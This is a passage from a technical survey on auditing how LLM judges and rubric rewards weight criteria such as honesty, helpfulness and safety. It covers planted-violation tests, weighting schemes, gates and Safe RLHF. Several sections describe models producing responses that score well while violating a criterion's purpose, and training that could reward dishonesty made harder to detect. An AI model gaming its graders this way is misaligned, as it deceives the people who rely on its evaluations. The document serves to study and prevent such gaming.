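| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26% | 29% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 7–10% | 10–13% | 87–91% |

The researchers conclude that many judges don't follow the rubric. But they also instructed the judge to consider how much each criterion should count for the task. A judge that put correctness first for code and style first for a poem would be following this instruction, and no single formula for all 500 questions would fit its decisions well. Technical failures may also have contributed. In the two sets of models that the DeepSeek figures cover, the software couldn't extract 13 to 17 percent of that judge's criterion verdicts and recorded them as no preference by default.

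High adherence doesn't prove that the weights are right either, so an auditor has to look at the fitted weights as well. A judge that decides every comparison on style alone has an R² of 1, because its style score predicts its verdict perfectly.

Adherence also has to be measured on individual judgments. When the researchers converted the judgments into Elo-style ratings of whole models, a weighted sum explained 99.8 percent of the variance. They see this as evidence that ratings hide a judge's inconsistency. Averaging hundreds of judgments cancels much of the random error, and a formula with six adjustable numbers can easily fit the ratings of about a dozen models.

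The study also tested whether the criteria had collapsed into one. Rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. Another measure, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, compares the correlations between two criteria with the correlations within each:

HTMT = r₁₂ / √(r₁₁ × r₂₂)

Here r₁₂ is the average absolute correlation between scores on criterion 1 and scores on criterion 2 across questions, and r₁₁ and r₂₂ are the average correlations between scores on the same criterion for different questions. If r₁₁ and r₂₂ are both 0.50 and r₁₂ is 0.48, the ratio is 0.96. This is well above the usual limit of 0.85, so the two sets of scores are almost interchangeable.

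Some of this overlap may be true halo. Part of it also came from the rubric, which told judges that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, and counted following style instructions as part of correctness.

A criterion can pass the collapse test and still be neglected. Conciseness did well on the test because its scores were distinct from those of the other criteria, but the judges largely ignored it in their overall verdicts. A criterion can also go unscored. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave no usable safety verdict in 33 percent of its judgments, often writing "N/A", compared with 0.1 percent for correctness. Counting missing scores by criterion takes little effort and can reveal this problem, although "N/A" may be a fair safety verdict when the question is about spreadsheets.

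In a follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) turn adherence into a measure of a judge's unreliability, √(1 − R²). They combine it with other measures to decide how far to compress the judge's scores and how much random noise to add. These adjustments can keep small score differences from looking meaningful, but they don't restore a neglected criterion's weight.

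### Planted violations

An auditor can avoid the problem of correlated criteria by adding one violation to each of many sound responses and averaging the drop in score. The drops can be compared across criteria only if the violations are equally serious, which the edits in *Style Outweighs Substance* were not.

Edits often change more than the auditor intended. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE* with film reviews and a reward model. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each one to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. In one case the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made the model appear to penalize opening vowels.

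Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. If a response y has the quality in question, the editor model first removes it, giving y′, and then restores it, giving y″. The effect of the quality is the average of

R(y″) − R(y′)

where R is the reward. Both versions have now been through the editor, so both have lost their typos. In the example, the second rewrite began with a vowel again and still scored −5.6, which correctly puts the effect at zero. The method costs little. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

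The proof that this works assumes that the editor's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the reward without interacting with the quality being tested. Honesty edits could easily break the first assumption. Inserting a false claim may make the text more specific and confident, while removing one may make it shorter and more cautious, and these side effects wouldn't cancel.

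For real reward models, simply comparing long responses with short ones suggested a much stronger preference for length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent length bias in these models came from how people had measured it.

PReMISE includes a harsher test, in which one model writes responses designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and a second model checks whether the violation is real. With PReMISE's own rubrics, 46.4 percent of attempts scored at least 7 out of 10 and the second model confirmed the violation. Rewriting the criteria to close loopholes lowered the figure to 36.0 percent and hardly changed the agreement between judges. These figures are rough because human annotators confirmed only 72.7 percent of the violations the second model reported.

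The results also show that agreement between judges is a poor guide to weak spots. Of the six sources, the rubrics with the lowest agreement (an α of 0.32) were the hardest to fool, with 30 percent of attempts succeeding. The rubrics that were easiest to fool, with 52 percent succeeding, had one of the highest levels of agreement (0.56).

### Do judges respond to the right changes?

A test that plants violations needs harmless edits as a control, because a judge that changes its verdict after any edit would catch every violation. Harmless edits alone are not enough either, because a judge that never changes its verdict would look perfectly stable. Chen and colleagues therefore measured, for each of seven judges, how often the verdict stayed the same after a harmless edit and how often it changed after an edit that should change it.

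They asked whether each scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits broadened a claim, for example by changing "some" to "all". Others made the claim more forceful, for example by deleting "may". Three people checked 478 edited pairs without knowing the purpose of each edit. A majority confirmed that the edit worked as intended in 246 of the 288 pairs where the correct verdict was supposed to change.

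Harmless edits were harder to write. The editor model lengthened sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In one batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought the meaning had changed in 67 percent of them. After the researchers added a program to block such phrases, the figure fell to 11 percent. Annotators still disagreed about whether extra detail changes a claim, so the researchers excluded all edits that added length.

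Each judge gave a numerical grade, and the researchers set each judge's cutoff so that at least 90 percent of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. On average, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5 percent of harmless edits but changed after only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have changed them.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Yes | 44.5% |
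| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the finding | Yes | 37.9% |
| Present one observation as a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Change the level of formality | No | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |

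The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56 percent of the meaningful edits, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, to 9 percent. All seven judges were better at noticing when an edit broadened a claim than when it made the claim more forceful. An honesty criterion that covers overconfidence would therefore lose much of its effect with these judges, whatever its weight in the rubric.

These judges had only one quality to assess, so the failures occurred before any weighing of criteria. Coarse grading may explain some of them. One judge's grades allowed only two cutoffs, so it could register a small change without changing its verdict. The results also cover only one, rather subtle kind of error, and judges may do better at catching an invented statistic or a dangerous instruction.

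### Real pairs in which criteria conflict

Planted errors may not resemble the ones models make. An auditor can instead search existing data for pairs where one response is more honest and the other more helpful, so the verdict has to favour one criterion over the other. The refusals that Movva and colleagues examined in LMArena involved such a conflict, between safety and giving users what they asked for.

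Suppose trusted graders have scored each response on both criteria. If one response leads by h levels on honesty and the other by u levels on helpfulness, the auditor can fit

P(the more honest response wins) = σ(w₁h − w₂u)

The two responses are equally likely to win when w₁h = w₂u, so the leads at that point give the ratio of the weights. If the rubric gives honesty twice the weight of helpfulness, a one-level lead on honesty should offset a two-level lead on helpfulness. If it offsets only a one-level lead, honesty has half its intended relative weight. The auditor can also fit separate weights for high-stakes and ordinary requests, as a policy like the one for InstructGPT's labellers would require.

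Selecting pairs this way magnifies labelling errors. Suppose honesty and helpfulness conflict in 10 percent of pairs, and the graders pick the wrong response as more honest 10 percent of the time. Correctly labelled conflicts make up 9 percent of all pairs (0.1 × 0.9), and false conflicts, in which one response is actually better on both criteria, make up another 9 percent (0.9 × 0.1). Half of the selected pairs are therefore false conflicts, and a judge that always chose the more honest response would seem to do so only half the time. If the auditor keeps only pairs on which two independent graders agree about honesty, false conflicts fall to 10 percent of the selected pairs.

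Real pairs also differ in ways that nobody scored. If the less honest responses are usually longer and better formatted, the auditor may attribute a preference to helpfulness when it has more to do with style. Planted errors and real conflicts have different weaknesses, so a result that appears with both methods is more convincing.

### A worked audit

Suppose a company uses an LLM judge that reads a whole rubric and gives each answer a score from 0 to 100. The rubric assigns 40 percent of the score to honesty, 40 percent to helpfulness and 20 percent to tone. Each criterion has five levels, so losing one level on honesty or helpfulness should lower the score by 10 points.

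The auditor picks 400 sound answers. An editor model inserts a false claim into 200 of them and removes a useful piece of advice from the other 200. It also makes a harmless rewording of every answer, and the auditor measures each drop from the reworded copy, so that both versions contain the editor's usual side effects. People who see only one criterion at a time confirm that each edit lowers the intended criterion by one level. The judge then scores everything, with these invented results:

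| | Honesty errors | Helpfulness errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 200 | 200 |
| Drop that the rubric implies | 10 points | 10 points |
| Average drop | 3.0 points | 9.0 points |
| Standard deviation of the drops | 12 points | 12 points |
| Standard error (12 / √200) | 0.85 points | 0.85 points |
| 95% interval | 1.3 to 4.7 | 7.3 to 10.7 |

The rubric implies that the two drops should have a ratio of 1. The measured ratio is 3.0 / 9.0, or 0.33. Its standard error is approximately

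0.33 × √((0.85 / 3.0)² + (0.85 / 9.0)²) ≈ 0.10

The 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 0.14 to 0.53, meaning that honesty has between a seventh and a little over half of its intended weight relative to helpfulness. If the auditor had relied on the three violations in a random sample of 300, the margin of error for the honesty drop alone would have been about 14 points either way, too wide for the audit to be conclusive.

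The conclusion depends on the errors being equally serious. If the false claims were minor enough to lower the rating by only half a level, the rubric would imply a drop of 5 points and a ratio of 0.5, which is inside the interval. Having people confirm that the errors are equally serious is therefore as important as the number of errors.

To find the cause, the auditor asks the judge about honesty alone. Suppose the judge flags 90 percent of the false claims and 5 percent of the harmless rewordings. Its gain is the difference, 0.85, so imperfect detection would reduce the expected drop only from 10 points to 8.5. Most of the loss must then occur when the judge combines the criteria or checks for all of them at once. If the judge flagged only 35 percent of the false claims, the gain would be 0.30, and imperfect detection alone would explain the 3-point drop.

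The same audit works for human raters who only choose between two responses. If they prefer the sound answer to the dishonest copy 60 percent of the time and to the unhelpful copy 80 percent, the Bradley–Terry formula converts these rates into score differences of 0.41 and 1.39, a ratio of 0.29.

### Which result counts as neglect?

The company should set a limit before it sees the results. It might call a criterion neglected if the whole interval for the ratio lies below 75 percent of the ratio that the rubric implies. In the example, the upper end is 0.53, so honesty counts as neglected. If the interval had run from 0.5 to 0.9, the audit would have been inconclusive and the company would have needed more pairs. A company may want a stricter limit for safety than for tone.

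Statistical significance is a poor substitute for such a limit. With enough pairs, a ratio of 0.97 will differ significantly from 1, even though the difference is too small to matter in practice. Even a criterion with its full weight may show no significant drop if there are only ten pairs.

If the honesty and helpfulness errors each lower the score by 4 points instead of 10, neither criterion has lost weight relative to the other. The judge may just be using a narrow range of scores, which doesn't matter if the developer only ranks responses. But the auditor should also check how much the score changes with qualities outside the rubric, such as length, because these may have gained the influence that the criteria lost.

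### Repeating the audit

Feuer and colleagues note that judges can drift and need to be re-evaluated periodically. The company can keep its edited pairs as an anchor set and grade them again whenever it changes the judge, the prompt or the rubric. If it uses human raters, it can mix the pairs into their ordinary work.

Detecting a change in a criterion's weight takes more material than checking severity, for which 20 essays were usually enough in Sunkavalli's simulations. Suppose the drop changes between two versions of a judge, and the size of that change has a standard deviation of 12 points across pairs. With 200 pairs, the company has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 2.4 points in the average drop. With 20 pairs, the change would have to be 7.5 points for the same chance of detection, so the company could easily fail to notice that honesty had lost half its weight.

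Frequent audits also produce false alarms. Testing five criteria every month means 60 tests a year, and at the usual 5 percent significance level about three of them will show a change when nothing has changed. The company should repeat the test on new pairs before acting on an alarm.

An anchor set also becomes less reliable over time. Human raters may start to recognize the pairs, and a judge may have seen them in training if the company has published them or reused them as examples. Newer models make different mistakes, perhaps fewer invented dates and more subtle overstatements. The company can keep part of the set fixed for comparison with earlier audits and regularly replace the rest with violations from its current model's answers.

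## Do explicit weights and minimum requirements protect a criterion?

Developers can state in advance how much each criterion counts, or make a criterion a condition for any credit. Both approaches keep the grader from deciding how much honesty or safety matters. However, a weight only determines how much a violation lowers the score, and a strict condition can deny credit to good responses along with bad ones.

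### One response under three rules

Fan and colleagues distinguish weighting, which scales each criterion's contribution, from aggregation, which determines how the contributions combine. To see why both matter, suppose a rubric assigns 40 percent of the score to honesty, 40 percent to helpfulness and 20 percent to tone, as in the worked audit. Response A gets full marks for helpfulness and tone but none for honesty, because it rests on an invented study. Response B gets full marks for honesty but is thin and stiff, so it gets a quarter of the marks for helpfulness and for tone.

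| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict from the judge in the audit | 88 | 58 |
| Sum with the written weights | 60 | 55 |
| Gate on honesty, then the sum | 0 | 55 |

The judge in the audit took off 3 points for each level of honesty lost, instead of 10, and 9 points for each level of helpfulness. A is four levels short on honesty and loses only 12 points. B loses 27 points on helpfulness and, if the judge gives tone its full weight, 15 on tone. A reader who sees only A's total of 88 can't tell that honesty failed. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists this as a drawback of letting the judge combine the scores.

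The written weights cut A's lead from 30 points to 5, but A still wins when the grader applies the rubric exactly. B would win only if honesty made up more than 43 percent of the total weight. With yes-or-no criteria, each essential criterion must outweigh all the non-essential ones combined to guarantee that a response meeting every essential criterion scores higher than one that fails any of them. If there are three equally weighted essential criteria, each needs more than a quarter of the total weight, leaving less than a quarter for everything else. Gunjal and colleagues give an essential item only as much weight as one important and one optional item together, which is far too little in a long rubric.

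A large enough penalty can also work as a gate. The formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* allows this because it gives faults negative weights and keeps the total between 0 and 1. In the single-turn tasks of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out banking tasks, each mandatory criterion that an agent fails subtracts 1 from the score. Since the score can't exceed 1 before the penalty, one failure always reduces it to 0.

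### Asking a model which criteria matter more

Each rubric needs its own weights, and language models often write a new rubric for every prompt. *Not All Criteria Matter* proposes importance-aware weighting, in which a language model compares criteria two at a time instead of giving each a number. The model gets the user's prompt and the rubric but no responses. It compares each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if both orders give the same result.

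The results fill a table in which the entry for criteria i and j is α if i is more important, 1/α if j is, and 1 otherwise. The number α is fixed in advance. The weights are the table's principal eigenvector, the set of weights w that solves

Aw = λw

where A is the table and λ is its largest eigenvalue. If all the comparisons fit together perfectly, a criterion that beats another gets exactly α times its weight.

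In one of the paper's examples, the question is what the capital of France is. A wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing beats a plain "Paris" when all criteria count equally. Suppose the rubric has only those three criteria, and the model ranks correctness above the other two, which it ranks equally. With α = 3, the weights are 60, 20 and 20 percent, and the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. With α = 2, the answers tie. If the rubric had four minor criteria instead of two, and the wrong answer met them all, it would win even with α = 3. A fixed ratio therefore protects an essential criterion less as the number of minor criteria grows.

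A consistency check looks for comparisons that contradict each other. For K criteria, the index is

(λ − K) / (K − 1)

The consistency index is 0 when the comparisons fit together perfectly. If the model puts honesty above helpfulness, helpfulness above tone and tone above honesty, no weights can satisfy all three comparisons, and with α = 3 the index is 0.67. Ranking the three without a cycle gives 0.07 rather than 0, because the fixed ratio puts the first criterion above the third by only as much as above the second. The method divides the index by the average index for random tables of the same size to get a consistency ratio. If that ratio is too high, the model repeats its comparisons with its earlier answers and reasons in view, and the new table replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

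On six benchmarks, the researchers measured how often the higher-scoring response was the one labelled as preferred. The largest gain over equal weights was from 72.0 to 76.2 percent, a relative increase of 5.79 percent. The other gains were 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Their method beat the best rival on each benchmark by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. The researchers also chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may favour their method.

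They also trained three small models with GRPO, using the scores as rewards. The table shows their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general response quality.

| Model | Before training | Trained with equal weights | Trained with importance-aware weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

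Because a language model makes the comparisons, its own priorities can still affect the weights. A model that always put tone above honesty could easily pass the consistency check. Preference benchmarks wouldn't reveal this bias if their labels shared it. Reweighting a judge to match labels, as in *JudgeProfile*, has the same weakness.

Still, an appealing response can't influence weights that the model set before receiving it, and a person can read the comparisons and correct them. The paper suggests adding comparisons from experts in fields such as healthcare, where the model's knowledge may be insufficient. A rubric with 14 criteria has 91 pairs to compare, so this takes some work.

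### Weighting by certainty

Pan and colleagues weight each criterion by how certain the judge's verdict is. They ask the judge about the criterion six times, with differently worded prompts that mean the same thing, and use the majority verdict. They then compare the amount of dissent with about 2,000 earlier judgments for which they have correct labels. Before rescaling, the weight is

(1 + number of earlier judgments with sᵢ ≥ s) / (N + 1)

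Here N is the number of earlier judgments, and sᵢ is the distance between the share of "yes" votes in judgment i and the correct answer, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For the new verdict, s is the distance between its vote share and the majority's answer. A unanimous verdict has s = 0 and gets a weight of 1. A 4–2 verdict has s = 1/3. If 20 percent of the earlier judgments were at least that far from the correct answer, the verdict's weight is about 0.2.

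Compared with equal weights, this method, called conformal weighting, raised agreement with preference labels by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points in all 15 combinations of three judges and five benchmarks. Qwen3-8B also had a higher win rate on Arena-Hard after training with these weights (76.5 percent) than after training with equal weights (61.9 percent).

But the formula has no term for importance, so it would give less weight to an important criterion that is hard to judge. Pan and colleagues say tone and helpfulness are harder to judge than format. Suppose a rubric has one item on honesty and two on format, and the judge is unanimous on format but splits 4–2 on honesty. With the weights above, honesty's share of the total falls from 33 percent to 9 percent (0.2 / 2.2).

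The weights also depend on the response, which may create a bad incentive. A response that tells an obvious lie but meets both format requirements fails honesty unanimously and scores 0.67. If vaguer wording splits the judge 4–2 against it, the response still fails honesty, but its score rises to 0.91. Training could therefore reward a model for making its dishonesty harder to judge. The benchmarks measure overall preference, so they can't show whether this happens.

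Pan and colleagues prove a limit on how often the method can discount correct judgments. For example, if new cases resemble the earlier ones, at most 10 percent of judgments can be both correct and weighted at 0.1 or less before rescaling. This limit applies to all criteria combined, so if honesty makes up only 5 percent of the judgments, the method could discount nearly every correct verdict on honesty without exceeding it. A developer could instead leave the weights alone and use the split votes to decide which verdicts on essential criteria to send to a person.

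### Are important criteria harder to judge?

*Autorubric* has some evidence on this question. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, graded long research reports from three AI systems against 931 criteria. AI researchers wrote the criteria and gave each a weight from 1 to 3.

| Weight | Pairs of judgments | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 990 | 74.2% | 0.477 |
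| 2 (supporting) | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.566 |
| 3 (core) | 381 | 80.8% | 0.532 |

The judges agreed somewhat more on the core criteria than on the least important ones, so important criteria aren't always harder to judge. But these criteria concern the content of research reports, and the pattern may not hold for honesty or safety.

The judges still disagreed on 19 percent of the core verdicts. Each question had about two core criteria, so if disagreements were independent, the judges would disagree on at least one of them in about 35 percent of reports. With a gate on core criteria, whether a report received any credit would often depend on the choice of judge. In 75 percent of the disagreements across all weights, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude marked it as unmet.

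### A gate in training

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. Each rubric separates essential criteria from additional ones, and scores run from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = m × f × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ)

where sᵢ is the score on criterion i and wᵢ is its weight. The gate m is 0 if at least one essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if at least two essential criteria score 0.5 or more but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. The factor f is 0 for faults such as endless repetition or mixed languages, and 1 otherwise. Additional criteria can therefore improve a response's reward only after it has met the essential ones.

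The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets and compared the rubric method with ordinary training that rewards only a correct final answer. Before training, the model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks. Ordinary training on the three datasets raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, and the rubric method raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. The rubric method also changed how the judge checks answers and how it spreads out bunched scores. No experiment removed only the gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

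The spreading can unexpectedly change which responses pass the gate. If all the responses in a group score above a threshold on a criterion, but not equally, the method maps the lowest score to 0.5 and the highest to 1. By the published formulas, a response slightly below the group's best on two essential criteria then counts as only partly meeting both and loses its entire reward, even if its original scores were 0.95. If all the responses score below the threshold, the best one gets 0.5 and can still pass the gate, which preserves some training signal when responses fail by different amounts.

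### The cost of a gate

When a response must meet every essential criterion to get any credit, one false alarm erases all the credit for a good response. If a judge wrongly fails 5 percent of the essential criteria that a response meets, and its errors are independent, a response that meets five essential criteria passes all five 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). With ten essential criteria, it passes all ten 60 percent of the time. In a weighted sum, the same errors would lower the response's score by 5 percent on average, however many criteria there are.

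A gate also gives a response that fails one essential criterion the same zero as a response that fails all of them. If the model passes the gate in 5 percent of its attempts, 66 percent of groups of eight contain no passing response and so give no training signal. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) defends partial credit because it can rank bad, partial and nearly complete answers early in training, when most attempts are flawed. A developer could start with a weighted sum and add the gate once the model passes more often. At a pass rate of 30 percent, only 6 percent of groups of eight would have no passing response.

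Other designs limit how much credit a violation removes. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, groups criteria into dimensions, and breaking a non-negotiable rule gives a penalty score only to the dimension containing that rule. This reduces the harm from a false alarm, but good scores on other dimensions can compensate for a real violation. *V-Rubrics* (2026) is stricter and cancels the credit for both the answer and the positive criteria when the judge confirms a serious fault. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) maps which criteria depend on others and adjusts their scores using probabilities instead of a cutoff. For example, credit for explaining a diagnosis could shrink as the diagnosis looks less likely to be right.

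### Separate labels and a limit on harm

Weights and minimum requirements need a separate score for each criterion, which a single choice between two responses doesn't provide. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore had crowdworkers label helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer can rank higher on helpfulness while a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness.

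Workers agreed with each other 69.00 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety, compared with 61.65 percent when they gave one overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90 percent of the separate labels but less than 80 percent of the overall ones. Narrower questions may be easier to answer consistently, so higher agreement doesn't prove that workers noticed more harm. But separate labels show when one response is more helpful and the other is safer, which a single overall choice would hide.

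Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a second model, the cost model, on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels tell the cost model where to put zero, so that unsafe responses get positive costs and safe ones negative costs. Comparisons alone can't do this. Training then maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. In practice, it maximizes

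R − λC

where R is the average reward, C is the average cost relative to the limit, and λ is a weight on harm. The algorithm raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme ones improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the moving weight.

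After three rounds of Safe RLHF training, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent, and human evaluators also rated the model as more helpful. Each round used new labels, and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement can't all be credited to labelling helpfulness and harmlessness separately. More direct evidence comes from relabelling the first round's responses with a single overall preference. Training on those labels improved helpfulness notably but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which released a larger dataset with separate labels, also reports that separate labels gave better results on both qualities than single ones.

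The limit applies to an average, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation. Two responses with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. Their method counts negative costs as zero, which raises the average to 2.5 and keeps the penalty active. In one experiment, they started from a model that met the average limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the average limit didn't make the model safer, but training with their method reduced the number of unsafe responses.

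Later methods tighten the limit in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model will meet it. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version of the model during training to satisfy several harmlessness limits. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing the model itself.

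### When the grader misses the violation

Explicit weights and minimum requirements mostly correct how much a violation counts once a grader has noticed it, and some can weaken a criterion in other ways.

| Remedy | Where it can help | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Importance-aware weighting | Weighting | Weighting, if the model ranks an important criterion low |
| Conformal weighting | Weighting, by reducing the effect of unreliable verdicts | Weighting of important criteria that are hard to judge |
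| Gate | Weighting | Training signal, if nearly every response fails |
| Separate labels with a limit on harm | Weighting, and training signal while harm exceeds the limit | Helpfulness, if the limit is too strict |

None of them corrects for problems that a rater or judge fails to notice. Checking 14 categories of harm may prompt raters to look more carefully, but Dai and colleagues didn't measure how many harms the raters missed. Conformal weighting gives full weight to a judge's mistaken verdict if the judge overlooks a lie under all six wordings.

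Even a gate can favour the dishonest response if the judge misses enough lies. Suppose the judge catches lies like the one in response A only 35 percent of the time and wrongly fails honest responses 5 percent of the time. A gets 100 points when the judge misses the lie and 0 otherwise, for an average of 65. B gets 55 points unless the judge wrongly fails it, for an average of about 52. At the same 5 percent error rate, B has the higher average only if the judge catches more than about 48 percent of such lies.
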